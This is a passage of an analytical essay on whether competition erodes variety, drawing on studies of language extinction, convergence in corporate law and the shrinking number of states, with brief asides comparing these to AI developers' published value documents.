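Amano, Sandel and colleagues (2014) had earlier reached a different answer in *Global distribution and drivers of language extinction risk*. They applied the criteria that conservationists use for species (a small range, a small population or a rapid decline) and classed 25% of languages as threatened. Range and population size depended largely on the environment. Rainy and mountainous regions have many small languages, which probably reflects how languages evolved over thousands of years. GDP per capita, however, was the best predictor of recent declines in speaker numbers, and the researchers named economic growth and globalization as the main causes.

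Bromham and colleagues found no association between GDP and language endangerment, whereas Amano and colleagues had earlier found one. The data may explain part of the difference, because Amano and colleagues had figures on change over time for only 649 languages. The choice of outcome cannot explain all of it, since they found the same link with GDP when they measured transmission to children instead of speaker numbers. A likelier reason is that their ten predictors included neither roads nor schooling. Rich countries have more of both, so GDP may have been standing in for them. Amano and colleagues also had to drop their index of globalization because it was too closely correlated with GDP for the model to separate the two. Their evidence therefore does not single out wealth as the cause, and the later study gives good reason to doubt that it is.

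Their data also show that languages with fewer than about 330 speakers (95% confidence interval 191 to 587) were mostly in steep decline, while many above that threshold grew about as fast as the world's population. The mathematical models predict a disadvantage for very rare languages, because languages with more speakers attract more people. But a language with 5,000 speakers is also tiny next to English or Hindi, and many languages of that size were not shrinking. Having enough people nearby to talk to seems to matter more than having a large share of a country's or the world's population.

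### Usefulness, parents and force

People may give up a language because another is more useful, because their parents chose the other language for them, or because somebody forced them to. These causes often work together, but they have very different implications for how competition affects variety.

Mufwene explains language loss mainly by usefulness. People adapt their speech to the economy where they have to make a living, and they feel pressure to change languages only once that economy has absorbed them. He gives prestige less weight. The Franks conquered Gaul but ended up speaking the Latin of the people they ruled, and the Norman rulers of England eventually took up English. In South Africa today, Afrikaans has millions of speakers and a strong position in society, yet well-off urban families increasingly raise their children in English, the language of white-collar work and foreign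 investors.

Those families also illustrate the second cause. The Conversation's *Loss of languages speaks volumes about changing times* reports that parents often choose consciously to use another language at home. Recent migrants to Australia, for instance, may speak English to their children to help them fit in. In Bisin and Verdier's model, parents' wish for children who resemble them protects minorities. That protection disappears when parents put the child's prospects first. Mufwene doubts that much of this is deliberate. He argues that most people intend to be bilingual but run out of occasions to use the older language, and the community notices the loss too late to reverse it. Either way, children stop learning the smaller language even though nobody wanted it to disappear.

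Bromham and colleagues acknowledge that present-day data on roads and incomes cannot capture the effects of force, including massacres of Indigenous people, punishment for speaking a language, and the removal of children from their parents. The greatest language losses so far have been in Australia, South America and the United States, all places that European settlers took over. In much of Africa, where only a small elite used colonial languages, most people went on speaking African ones.

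Neither global study can show how much language loss came from competition, and Mufwene's history of North America suggests why it may be impossible to separate competition cleanly from other causes. Disease and killing destroyed many Native American peoples along with their languages. In the nineteenth century, settlers took more and more of the survivors' land and confined them to barren reservations. Unable to support themselves there, people turned to the settlers' economy and learned English to get by in it. An observer who saw only that last step would think they had freely chosen the more useful language, even though conquest had removed the alternatives. Schooling is just as ambiguous, because a state may compel attendance that many parents want anyway.

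European immigrants to North America offer a cleaner test of whether economic competition can displace languages, since nobody conquered them. According to Mufwene, colonists from outside Britain long lived in national enclaves and kept their own languages. They gave up those languages mainly in the nineteenth century, after the English-speaking economy had prevailed and absorbed them. Pennsylvania Dutch survived among people who stayed apart from that economy. The state contributed to the shift through schools that taught mostly in English, but the case is still good evidence that competition within a single economy can be enough to displace a language. The worldwide total of lost languages greatly overstates the effect of competition alone, because so much of the loss began with violence and dispossession.

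### Where small languages hold on

In many multilingual regions, people from different groups trade and marry without giving up their languages. Mufwene describes communities with fairly equal relations, where people learn each other's languages or use a regional one between groups, and see no reason to change what they speak at home. This fits Bromham and colleagues' finding about neighbours. The languages also seem to occupy different ecological niches. Mufwene's rule is that home languages compete with each other, as do languages of wider communication. A member of the African elite may use French or English at the office and still need a local language to get a fair price at the market, or to address the spirits of ancestors, who are not expected to understand foreign languages.

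A community keeps using several languages only while each has a separate use. Pacific islanders who move to the city have been adopting pidgins, which they once used to deal with other groups, as their home languages. Roads and jobs can make two languages serve the same use, which may be why they do more damage than having a dozen other languages nearby.

Low status doesn't always doom a language either. Gullah, an English creole of the southeastern United States, has outlived predictions of its death since the late nineteenth century. Pressure from wealthy newcomers buying up land on Hilton Head, South Carolina, helped to revitalize the language. Speakers shut out of the richer economy gain little by switching languages, and a threatened group may value its own speech more. Because this kind of survival comes partly from exclusion, it is an uncomfortable model for anyone who wants to preserve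 variety.

Governments can also protect a language. Welsh and Basque now have official status and schools that teach in them, and linguists often cite Welsh as a success. Lyle Campbell, quoted in Discover's *Why Are So Many Languages Dying Out?*, says this depends on what success means. Very few revival efforts have produced new generations of native speakers who use the language in daily life, but more have raised the number of people who can speak it. Bromham and colleagues found that official recognition was not enough to reduce endangerment across the world. But governments tend to act when a language is already in trouble, so even a law that slows a decline will be associated with a declining language. This makes the finding weaker evidence against protection than it seems. Protection also needs funding every year. Crystal lists teacher training and children's books among the costs,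 and adds that none of it works unless the speakers want the language to last.

Hebrew's revival went further than any of these. The encyclopedia article *Extinct language* calls it the only large-scale revival of a language that had dropped out of everyday speech. Hebrew had survived for millennia in worship, so there were texts and people who could read them. Jewish immigrants to Palestine in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries spoke Yiddish, Ladino and Judeo-Arabic dialects, among others, and needed a common language. Later they had a state that used Hebrew. The incentive to adopt a widely shared language mostly helped Hebrew, because speakers of all the others could agree to share it, and few endangered languages will ever be in that position.

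### Whether values go with the language

Crystal holds that 6,000 languages express 6,000 visions of the world, and that half of those visions are about to disappear. In the Los Angeles Times' *Researchers say a language disappears every two weeks*, the linguist K. David Harrison says more specifically that when a language is lost, centuries of thinking about seasons, sea creatures, edible flowers and myths are lost with it. If a language were a value system in this sense, the figures above would mean that differing values are in serious danger of disappearing.

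Mufwene rejects the idea that losing a language means losing a culture. Brazilians speak Portuguese, but their culture differs from Portugal's. People reshape the languages they adopt, as they do religions. Catholicism, for example, took on local practices in South America, the Philippines and Africa. Bromham and colleagues are far more worried about language loss than Mufwene is, but they also note that a population may thrive and keep a strong ethnic identity after it changes languages.

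Harrison and Mufwene can both be right, because losing a language can destroy knowledge without destroying values. When the last person who uses a plant's name dies, the name and what people knew about the plant may be lost, but a family can go on teaching in English or Spanish what children owe their parents. Some values may well depend on stories, rituals or forms of address that translate badly, but neither global study measured values, so the extinction figures don't show how many do. Surveys found that countries' values grew further apart during the decades when these languages were dying.

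Values may also be more likely than languages to survive globalization, because a belief about which lives are worth living gains much less from being widely shared than a language does. A common language lets people understand each other even if they agree on nothing else. Two enemies can negotiate in English, and two AI lineages can both answer in English whatever their developers trained them to want.

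## Corporate law and the form of organizations

Business corporations have become far more alike over the past two centuries. They benefit from a common form, much as speakers benefit from a common language, but sociologists have found other reasons for the resemblance. Sociologists use the term "isomorphism" for the process by which organizations in the same field become alike.

Max Weber attributed the spread of bureaucracy mainly to competition in markets. DiMaggio and Powell, in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), argued that states and professions had since become the main force behind it. They also pointed out that once organizations form a recognizable field, people who rationally try to change their own organization paradoxically end up making it more like the others.

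### Coercion, imitation and training

DiMaggio and Powell distinguished coercive, mimetic and normative isomorphism, and Beckert's *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* (2010) collects examples of each. Coercive isomorphism occurs when an organization depends on somebody who can demand that it take a particular form. After a hostile takeover, the buyer may force its own structure on the company it bought, and the International Monetary Fund may require a government to carry out certain reforms in return for a loan.

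Mimetic isomorphism is the tendency of organizations to copy one another when they don't know what works. Many American cities adopted "zero tolerance" policing after New York did so in the 1990s, although nobody could establish that it reduced crime. Copying is attractive partly because it protects decision-makers from blame if the policy fails, since they only did what others would have done.

Normative isomorphism comes from shared training and professional networks. Before 1945, cartels largely organized German industry, and the country had no tradition of antitrust law. The American occupation authorities found a small group of economists who opposed cartels and were then on the margins of their profession. The authorities sponsored training and visits to the United States for them and helped them into positions where they could draft legislation. Germany passed an antitrust law in 1957,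 and the professional community that grew up around it later influenced European law. Because an occupying army started this process, it involved coercion as well as professional training.

None of these processes requires the copied form to work better than the one it replaced, so the spread of a form is poor evidence of its merit. Adopting the form may not even change much in practice. Boxenbaum's *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* describes a related claim in the same literature, that organizations often separate their formal structure from how they actually work.

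Beckert accepts all three processes but denies that they lead only to similarity. Colonial rulers could have reproduced their own institutions abroad but often chose not to, especially when it came to political rights. Professional training can preserve national differences if each country trains its people differently. In the nineteenth century, French, British and American policymakers faced similar problems with railways but organized the industry differently because each group followed its own country's ideas about regulation. Imitation also stops where people regard the model as foreign. German lawmakers in the early twentieth century rejected a British-style estate tax as culturally alien, without arguing that it would fail. Even willing imitators adapt what they copy, as *The Emulation of Western Organizational Patterns in Meiji Japan* notes about countries that industrialized late.

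Beckert adds competition as a fourth process that can also produce either convergence or divergence. Companies that sell a standardized product and compete on cost are under pressure to adopt the same methods. Companies that can differentiate their product look for a niche instead, and a country can support them with institutions that suit one industry, as the Netherlands has done for transport. In the ecological models, too, the outcome depends on whether competitors can occupy different niches. Beckert concedes that the conditions are still "relatively vague", which is a serious weakness because a theory in which every process can produce either result will fit any outcome once it is known.

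### The end of history for corporate law

The boldest claim of convergence among organizations comes from two law professors. Hansmann and Kraakman (2001), in *The End of History for Corporate Law*, predicted that the developed world would settle on a single "standard model", in which shareholders have ultimate control of the company and managers must serve their interests. Shareholders without a controlling stake receive strong protection against those who have one, and the market value of the shares is the main measure of success. The argument runs roughly as follows:

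1. The basic form of the corporation has already converged. Before 1800 only a handful of specially chartered companies combined legal personality, limited liability, ownership by investors, management under a board, and transferable shares. By about 1900 every major commercial jurisdiction offered a standard legal form with all five.
2. The rivals to shareholder control have lost their appeal. Managers with wide discretion tended to serve themselves. Worker representation put groups with conflicting interests on the same board. State direction lost credibility with the collapse of communism and Japan's poor economic performance after 1989.
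3. Shareholders need control more than other groups do. They receive whatever is left after the company has paid everybody else, and a contract can't adequately protect a claim of that kind. Workers and customers can rely on contracts and regulation.
4. Companies run for shareholders have a competitive advantage, especially in raising money from investors.
5. Share ownership is spreading, partly through pension funds, and this creates a large interest group in favour of shareholder control.
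6. Elite opinion therefore converges first. Company practice follows, and legislation comes last.

Hansmann and Kraakman claim that managers who answer only to shareholders will do the most for society as a whole, provided that other laws protect everyone else. They do not hold that shareholders matter more than other people.

The fourth step is a modest claim, because a company whose owners accept low returns can keep reinvesting, charge less than its rivals and take over a market even if it is less efficient. Shareholder-run companies may then leave that market because they watch their returns. Hansmann and Kraakman expected these companies to win mostly among start-ups and in new or fast-changing industries, which would confine the other models to older firms. On this account, competition reduces variety mainly by affecting which kinds of company grow, and old kinds may last a long time.

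Hansmann and Kraakman also acknowledge that the whole world can converge on a bad rule. Limited liability everywhere protects shareholders from paying for injuries their company causes to outsiders. They think this encourages companies to take excessive risks and that the costs far outweigh the benefits. The rule survives because people don't know in advance that a company will injure them, so they can neither bargain with the company nor organize against it. A jurisdiction that changed the rule on its own would also find the new rule hard to enforce, since companies or their shareholdings could move elsewhere. Competition between jurisdictions therefore protects a uniform rule at the expense of people who have no part in the competition.

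The evidence for the standard model's superiority was thin. Hansmann and Kraakman relied on the strong American economy of the 1990s and the weaker economies of Germany, Japan and France. Welsh, Spender and colleagues (2014) reply in *The end of the 'End of History for Corporate Law'* that the 2008 financial crisis spread from the United States, and that Germany recovered quickly, partly because workers had seats on company boards. Neither episode is much of a test, because many other things affect an economy's performance over a decade. Welsh and colleagues also challenge the fifth step. The share of Americans who owned stock fell from 65% in 2007 to 52% in 2013, and ownership remains concentrated among the wealthy.

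*Reflections on the End of History for Corporate Law* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 2011), published ten years after the original article, separated three claims that readers had conflated: that opinion is converging on the standard model, that the model is efficient, and that law and practice are converging on it. Hansmann and Kraakman defended the claim about opinion most strongly. They thought the efficiency claim was weakest where people would give up some productivity for a stable job in a familiar town. They reported that law and practice had converged faster than they would have predicted, with similar reforms in disclosure, insider trading and takeovers. But they did not expect countries ever to agree fully on details such as how to nominate directors, and they granted that this left most current debates in corporate law unresolved.

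Hansmann and Kraakman also say that the whole trend depends on capital being able to cross borders. Capital markets were very open before the First World War, and corporate law was converging then too. War and depression closed those markets, and worker representation in Germany, state direction in France and Japan, and family dominance in Sweden all arose during the isolation that followed. Hansmann and Kraakman think another closure could cause countries to start diverging again. If they are right, separation protected variety in corporate law much as it protects the smaller language in the models with barriers.

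### Owners who would lose from reform

The best-known reason to doubt their prediction is path dependence, the tendency of earlier choices to make some later ones difficult or impossible. Lucian Bebchuk and Mark Roe applied the idea to corporate ownership in 1999. Hansmann and Kraakman set out the argument in order to answer it. In a country that protects small shareholders poorly, a family with a controlling stake can divert some of the company's earnings to itself. Better protection would end this, so the family opposes it. The family chooses the directors, can refuse to sell its shares, and, together with similar families, may have enough political influence to block new laws. The original pattern of ownership thus preserves the weak legal protection that made it profitable.

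To illustrate the dispute, suppose a family controls a company worth 100 and owns 30% of its shares. The family diverts 20 to itself and receives 30% of the remaining 80, for a total of 44. A reform would end the diversion and raise the company's value to 110, but leave the family with only 33. The family therefore blocks the reform, although the company as a whole would gain.

Hansmann and Kraakman reply that the family could buy out the other shareholders first. If it pays 56, the value of their shares under the old arrangement, and then reforms the company, it ends up with 110 − 56 = 54, which is more than 44. Bebchuk and Roe's argument holds if the law makes the family share the gain. At a price of 77, the value of the other shares after the reform, the family would again end up with 33 and would refuse. The purchase is worthwhile at any price below 66. Hansmann and Kraakman think a low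 price is likely, because a legal system that lets controlling owners exploit small shareholders will probably also let them force those shareholders out cheaply.

That answer applies only to owners who want money. Some would rather preside over a business empire, employ their relatives or look after their home town. Hansmann and Kraakman expected such owners to grow poorer than other investors and gradually lose political influence. But they also explained how a company that accepts low returns can expand at its rivals' expense, so these owners' decline could be very slow.

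A government can also avoid the fight over reform by keeping the old law and adding a second set of rules that companies can choose to follow. Hansmann and Kraakman's example in 2001 was the Neuer Markt, a section of the Frankfurt stock exchange with stricter standards for young companies. It "failed spectacularly", as they later admitted, but Brazil's similar Novo Mercado succeeded and ended a long deadlock over reform.

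Something comparable has happened to codetermination, the German system in which employees elect half of the supervisory board of a large company. A company that adopts the European Union's own corporate form must keep the level of worker representation it already has. If it has fewer than 500 employees when it converts, it never needs any worker representatives, however large it becomes. Hansmann and Kraakman concluded in 2011 that codetermination was clearly disappearing. Three years later, Welsh and colleagues judged that the European model had proved much more robust than Hansmann and Kraakman's original article predicted. Both judgements have some basis, because path dependence can keep a country's established companies under a rule for decades while new ones avoid it, which preserves old variety without renewing it.

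### Different rules with the same effect

Ronald Gilson suggested in 2000 that companies in different countries may come to behave alike while those countries' laws stay different, which he called functional convergence. In Hansmann and Kraakman's account of the idea, formal law is part of a larger set of institutions that changes slowly, so countries find different ways to solve the same problem. Gilson expected functional convergence to happen faster than convergence of legal form.

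Their article contains a good example, though they do not present it as one. A hostile bidder could once offer to buy only part of a company, which frightened shareholders into selling so that they would not be left as a powerless minority. European countries responded by requiring anyone who acquires control to buy all the shares at a single price. In the United States, boards developed the "poison pill", a defence that makes a hostile purchase ruinously expensive, and courts limited its use. The rules look quite different, but coercive partial bids disappeared under both. Comparing only the texts of the laws would have shown the difference in rules but not the similarity in results.

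Hansmann and Kraakman think that such close substitutes are rarer than Gilson implied. They also expect some to disappear even if none is better. American and international accounting standards, for instance, seemed about equally good, but investors who compare companies across borders would save money if everybody used the same standards. This is positive frequency dependence, as with languages. In 2007 the American securities regulator began to let foreign companies report under the international standards without converting their results to American standards. Hansmann and Kraakman describe this as a step towards a single standard. It could also help both standards survive, because there is less reason to give up either once investors and regulators accept both.

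*Convergence and Persistence in Corporate Law and Governance* (Gordon, 2017) surveys about 15 years of research, including attempts to score and compare national laws, and finds "divergence in convergence". Gordon attributes much of the convergence to global governance institutions, which pressed for reform after deciding that poor corporate governance had been a major cause of the East Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s. Laws within the European Union converged less than one might expect. Gordon argues that this happened because member states wanted to obstruct the growth of companies that spanned the Union, not because their local rules were especially efficient.

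This supports DiMaggio and Powell's emphasis on states and professions. Hansmann and Kraakman gave competition a larger role, but even they credited international law firms, accountants, investment banks and consultants with spreading the standard model. Investors still matter. Gordon finds that fewer foreign companies now list their shares in the United States partly because emerging economies have raised their own standards, and companies that need outside capital have an incentive to want those standards. Market and official pressure favored the same standards in this case, so it is hard to say how much effect either would have had alone.

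### What sixty legal systems have in common

Hutchison's *Reassessing the End of History* (2025) compares directors' duties and shareholders' rights in 60 jurisdictions. According to Hutchison, neither side in this debate had offered much systematic evidence. The last column below, calculated from Hutchison's counts, gives the chance that two different jurisdictions picked at random fall on opposite sides of the question.

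| Rule | Jurisdictions with the rule | Chance that two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Only shareholders vote for directors | 48 (80%) | 33% |
| Shareholders have strong powers to remove and replace directors | 43 (72%) | 41% |
| Directors' duties are limited to the owners' financial interests | 34 (57%) | 50% |

In the other 26 jurisdictions, directors' duties extend to groups such as creditors and employees, or to the environment. Countries are thus split almost evenly on what a company is for, but they agree considerably more about who chooses the people in charge. **Stated purposes can stay varied while the rules that decide who holds power become alike.** This is the most important finding in the debate over corporate law for judging whether differing values will survive competition.

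The gap is one of degree, however. One jurisdiction in five gives somebody other than shareholders a vote, and more than a quarter do not give shareholders strong powers of removal. The totals also do not show how often the rules occur together. At least 14 of the 26 jurisdictions with broad duties restrict the vote to shareholders, because only 12 jurisdictions in the whole sample do not. But from the totals alone, it is possible that no jurisdiction combines broad duties, a shareholder-only vote and strong powers of removal.

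Hutchison concludes that corporate law "appears to have converged" on shareholder primacy. A single cross-section can't establish this, since it shows how similar the laws are now but not whether they have become more similar. Shareholder voting could be common because countries recently adopted it or because they never had anything else. Hansmann and Kraakman's history gives some support to the second possibility. They date the basic corporate form to the nineteenth century, trace the main departures from shareholder control to the middle of the twentieth, and note that most smaller companies never departed from it. Galton's problem arises here too, since countries borrow laws from each other. Chinese company law, for example, derives from German law.

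Hutchison's most surprising result concerns Delaware, the American state whose law has long dominated discussion of the subject. Delaware makes it relatively hard for shareholders to replace the board quickly and gives directors wide freedom to resist a takeover, but it requires more firmly than most jurisdictions that directors use this freedom for the shareholders' financial benefit. Delaware counts as only one jurisdiction, but 344 of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, were incorporated there in 2024, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Texas, Delaware, and the New Controller Primacy* (2025).

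American companies can choose which state's law governs them, and Hansmann and Kraakman thought that such competition between states could be a powerful force for convergence on efficient law. It has brought most of the largest American companies under Delaware's law, but that law differs from corporate law in most of the world. Competition between states may not reward a single best product. *Should Corporate Law Go Private* (2025) describes it as competition between differentiated products, and finds that interest groups shaped Delaware's 2025 reforms in ways that did not improve the state's competitive position. After Tesla moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, both states changed their laws. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, this shows a new "controller primacy", which favours dominant shareholders over the rest.

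Hutchison suspects the differences come from who owns companies. In much of the world, families, banks or governments hold controlling stakes, and strong shareholder rights suit them. American companies have traditionally had many small, scattered shareholders who find it hard to act together, so the law has relied more on directors. Hutchison offers this as speculation, since the database does not test it. If it is correct, corporate law will stay varied as long as ownership does, and the recent rise of dominant shareholders in the United States would help explain why Delaware is changing.

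### Does purpose or control decide what companies do?

Hutchison argues that control matters more. If only shareholders can vote, directors who put employees or the environment first risk losing their seats. Financial incentives also push directors to favor shareholders. Canadian law permits directors to consider other interests, but Hutchison's earlier research on mergers and acquisitions there indicates that they overwhelmingly try to maximize value for shareholders. Hansmann and Kraakman add that courts seem unable to enforce duties to several groups at once precisely enough to make managers behave better.

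On this view, changing a company's stated purpose will have little effect unless it also changes who has power. Ang (2021) finds that Britain, Australia, Singapore and other common-law countries increasingly require directors to consider wider interests, and sees the start of a shift away from shareholder primacy. If Hutchison is right, companies in those countries will behave much as before, because shareholders still choose the directors. The same distinction between purpose and power would apply to the documents in which AI developers publish their systems' values. These could differ widely even if everyone with the power to retrain the systems answers to similar investors.

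The Canadian evidence supports a weaker conclusion. A law that merely permits directors to consider employees also lets them ignore employees, so its effects don't show what a binding duty would do. Mergers are also when shareholders have the most money at stake. And the abstract of *Reassessing the End of History* claims only that duties appear to have little effect on legal outcomes. A duty might still influence what directors discuss or whom they consult, even if it never decides a lawsuit.

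Delaware also fits the argument poorly. If the power to remove directors decides how they behave, Delaware's directors should be less devoted to shareholders than directors elsewhere, but Hutchison describes them as bound by a strict duty to maximize shareholder value. Either that duty affects what they do, which would mean stated purposes matter at least when courts take them seriously, or something else keeps them serving shareholders, such as their pay or the threat of a takeover. Counting laws cannot settle this, but comparing the decisions companies make under different combinations of duties and voting rights would help.

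Formal control rights can also give little actual influence. Scattered shareholders, for example, may never organize to use their votes. In Germany's large companies, the chairman, who represents the shareholders, has a second vote if the supervisory board is tied, so shareholders should in theory always prevail. Hansmann and Kraakman cite anecdotal evidence that boards go to great lengths to avoid a tie-breaking vote. They also suggest that companies limit the drawbacks of codetermination by winning over the worker representatives. A group's actual influence may therefore be greater or smaller than its formal power.

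The most important objection is that control rights determine whose values count, but not what those values are. Lipton (2025) argues that people devised shareholder primacy largely to keep politics out of business, and that it cannot do so because any system for directing so much capital will attract political conflict. Hansmann and Kraakman similarly concede that managers should do what shareholders as a group would prefer, and that most shareholders presumably don't want a company to cheat its customers or pollute, even if this is legal and profitable. In their model, a company may be generous to its workers, but how generous depends on the shareholders' norms.

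Two companies with identical voting rules can pursue very different ends if their owners want different things. Gordon finds that the debate has turned from whether shareholders come first to "which shareholders", since long-established families and large institutional investors may want stability as well as efficiency. China is a more extreme case. It adopted many Western company laws, but Welsh and colleagues report that its corporate governance did not converge with the Anglo-American kind, mainly because the state dominates large listed companies as both shareholder and regulator. Hansmann and Kraakman guessed in 2011 that Chinese state bodies would eventually prefer profits to political goals, as other shareholders do.

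## The number of states and the variety of regimes

A state that loses a war may lose its territory, its laws and any say over its future, whereas a failed company's workers and capital usually go to other companies. If competition between human groups ever leaves a single winner, it should do so among states. Robert Carneiro, the anthropologist who applied the principle of competitive exclusion to states, projected in 1978 that a single world state would eventually remain.

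### From half a million to 193

Carneiro estimates in the 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State* that the number of independent political units peaked at about half a million around 1500 BC. Most were villages. Villages kept splitting and founding new ones, but larger units absorbed them faster than they appeared, and by 2005 only 193 independent units remained.

Carneiro argues that war drives this process, but mainly where the losers have nowhere to go. The Kuikuru, whom he studied in central Brazil, lived in one independent village of about 145 people. Their farming was more productive than that of the Inca, who ruled some ten million, so poor harvests can't explain why no comparable state arose in the Amazon. A defeated Amazonian village could clear another patch of forest and live there about as well as before. On the coast of Peru, farmland lay in short valleys between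 desert, mountains and sea. Once people had filled a valley, a defeated village had to stay and submit. Conquest then combined villages into chiefdoms, and later chiefdoms into kingdoms.

Many early states arose in similarly enclosed places, including the Nile valley and the Valley of Mexico. The Maya and the Olmec did not live in such places, so Carneiro added two conditions to cover them: concentrated food supplies, and neighbours who block the way out. Such additions make a theory harder to refute. The role of conquest is also in doubt. In *Fission, Fusion and Quantisation in Global Political Evolution*, Widdowson cites a cross-cultural study that found hardly any conquest among village societies, and suggests that villages may instead have accepted a common authority to settle their disputes. Carneiro (2012), in *Answers to Critiques*, tentatively proposed that the first chiefdoms grew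 out of wartime alliances whose leaders stayed in charge, but he still regarded war as the main means of building larger units.

The date of a world state is much less certain than the downward trend. Chase-Dunn (1990) reports in *World State Formation* that Carneiro extended the trends of the last two thousand years and arrived at about AD 2300 as the most probable date. By 2005 Carneiro would say only that a world state, if it came, would take hundreds or maybe thousands of years. A fall from half a million to 193 in 3,500 years is a halving about every 310 years. At that pace, one state would remain around the year 4350.

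A plain count also gives Tuvalu the same weight as China. In *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) instead use the effective number with q set at 2, as political scientists do for parties. By population, that number is already below 18, because China and India each have more than a sixth of the world's people. Trends over 5,000 years point to a single state around the year 3700 by area and around 5000 by population, or 4600 when they also account for the size of the largest states. They stress that the number and size of states have often changed radically within a single century, which makes even a steady 5,000-year trend a poor guide to the next few generations.

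Over the past two centuries, economic integration has accompanied both political consolidation and fragmentation. By one count, the world had 125 sovereign states in 1820, 54 on the eve of the First World War, and more than 190 by 2010. International trade grew rapidly in the nineteenth century and again after 1945. Many of the new states came out of colonial empires. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* treats decolonization as partly masking a longer trend towards larger powers, since the leading state was first the Netherlands, then Britain, then the United States. But a leading power can emerge without a world state. The number of independent states more than tripled during the century in which the United States became dominant.

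### Why several states survive

According to Chase-Dunn, the political scientist David Wilkinson listed 23 "universal empires", each of which conquered all its serious rivals, and 32 systems of competing states. The empires lasted about 200 years on average, and the 15 state systems whose duration Wilkinson could estimate lasted about 380. Chase-Dunn suspects that some of these state systems were really two large empires facing each other, and that a stricter definition would lower the average for state systems. Even so, domination by a single state has usually been temporary.

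Alliances are one reason several states can last. A state that comes close to dominating the others gives them a motive to combine against it, as Europe's powers did against Napoleon. Great size then becomes a disadvantage, which is a form of negative frequency dependence. Would-be conquerors have succeeded mostly by defeating their rivals one at a time. Wilkinson adds that several states are more likely to last where there is an open frontier, where cultures differ, and where weapons are cheap and favour the defender.

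None of this explains how Nauru, with roughly 12,000 people, keeps its independence. *Sovereignty at the Extremes* (2016), by the political scientist J. C. Sharman, argues that the present international system lets very small states multiply and survive. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition drove it out within seven months. Trade also helps, because a small country that can sell abroad doesn't need a large home market. Today's small states don't have to move away to survive, as Carneiro's defeated Amazonian villages did, because others rarely try to conquer them.

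Wilkinson associates systems of competing states with rapid innovation, lasting cultural variety and more war, and universal empires with uniformity, less innovation and more peace. But conquest does not remove a people's values at once. In the sixteenth century Coosa, a large chiefdom in what is now Georgia, left conquered chiefs in office, and one of them stopped paying tribute and broke away. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia, avoided this problem by replacing local chiefs with his own relatives. *The Evolution of Geopolitics and Imperialism in Interpolity Systems* (Chase-Dunn and Khutkyy, 2015) points out that written law and a means of enforcing it allow a state to govern people who do not share its rulers' values. Conquest can therefore turn diversity between groups into diversity within a group, which lasts only as long as the conqueror tolerates it.

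### How the territorial state displaced its rivals

The sociologist Charles Tilly counted some 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Those that remained had also become more alike. Free cities, leagues of towns, Church lands and loose empires had mostly given way to territorial states, each with one government that claimed final authority within fixed borders. *War, Trade, and State Formation* (Spruyt 2007) names Tilly among the scholars who revived the study of the state after political science had largely left it to historians.

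Tilly's explanation is war. As armies grew larger and more expensive, rulers needed more money and men, and they built tax offices, courts and a civil service to obtain them. These organizations generally outlived the wars that produced them. Chase-Dunn and Khutkyy describe a similar process over a much longer period, in which each bout of warfare left political units better organized for the next. France and England could draw on both capital and people, while Venice had few people and Russia had little commerce. Once wars required mass armies raised at home, states like France and England had the advantage.

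Hendrik Spruyt puts more weight on trade. A territorial ruler could standardize coins, weights and courts, and could bind all subjects to a treaty. The Hanseatic League, an association of trading towns in northern Europe, could do neither reliably. Its members could benefit from a common policy while ignoring its burdens, and the League was reluctant to give foreign rulers a definitive list of its towns, so nobody knew exactly which ones an agreement covered. Territorial states preferred to deal with one another and gradually shut out organizations that could not make dependable commitments. Like a common accounting standard, the territorial state became more useful as more of Europe adopted it.

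The change was slow. Venice stayed independent until 1797, the Holy Roman Empire lasted until 1806, and the victorious territorial states ruled overseas empires well into the twentieth century.

Other regions followed a similar course. The Scholar's Stage's *Darwin and War in Ancient China, Sengoku Japan, and Early Modern Europe* argues that a Darwinian process led warring states in all three places to build bureaucracies, consolidate their territory and raise mass infantry armies. Its author now considers the European part the weakest. The wars left China (in 221 BC) and Japan (around 1600) with one government each, but Europe with many. Competition can evidently make rivals alike even when more than one survives.

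Sharman, in *Empires of the Weak*, rejects the Darwinian account. For war to select the best institutions, states must either learn from it or be eliminated if they are badly organized. Learning is hard because major wars are infrequent and their results depend on many things besides institutions, so rulers easily draw the wrong lesson. Elimination works only if weak states die often enough for better ones to replace them, and Sharman argues that weak states seldom died. Europeans had no general military superiority between 1500 and the late eighteenth century. Sharman attributes their expansion to deference towards strong Asian and African rulers, disease in the Americas, and power at sea. *Myths of military revolution* adds that European expeditions overseas lacked what supposedly gave European armies their edge at home.

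This is a serious problem for the view that the European form of state spread around the world because it won battles. It is less of a problem for Tilly's account of Europe itself, where hundreds of political units did disappear. But many of those disappeared through marriage and inheritance, as when one family came to hold the crowns of both Castile and Aragon, so military defeat explains only part of the fall from 500 to 25.

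### What competition constrains

The political scientist Allan Dafoe has a more limited theory of what competition does, which he calls military-economic adaptationism. It comes out of an old dispute over whether technology shapes society or society shapes technology. Dafoe argues that both sides can be right at different scales. Within one country, or over a few years, people can often choose which technologies and institutions to adopt. Over long periods and across many competing societies, those that adopt whatever increases wealth and military force tend to outgrow the others, conquer them or be copied by them. Competition therefore constrains the features of a society that affect wealth and force, and leaves the rest relatively free.

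The length of time matters because differences in growth compound. Suppose two economies start out equal, and one grows by 3% a year while a custom holds the other to 2%. After a century, the second economy is only about 38% as large as the first. If the custom lowers annual growth by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the second economy ends up about 1% smaller, a gap its rivals would hardly notice. A value system can survive strong competition if acting on it puts its holders at little disadvantage.

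Japan fits this theory well. Under the Tokugawa shoguns it had few foreign contacts and no serious foreign war for more than two centuries, and its weapons changed little. After American warships arrived in 1853, it rebuilt its army, industry and schools within a few decades, largely on Western models, but did not adopt Christianity.

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad traced the spread of twenty important technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, through nearly 160 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted them faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. They propose that new technology hurts established industries, which lobby against it, and that leaders are more willing to resist this lobbying when they fear falling behind foreign rivals. In 1931, for instance, Stalin warned that the Soviet Union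 was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up. The result is less secure than the large number of observations suggests, because the whole world has only one distribution of power at a time, and that distribution changed greatly only a few times in two centuries.

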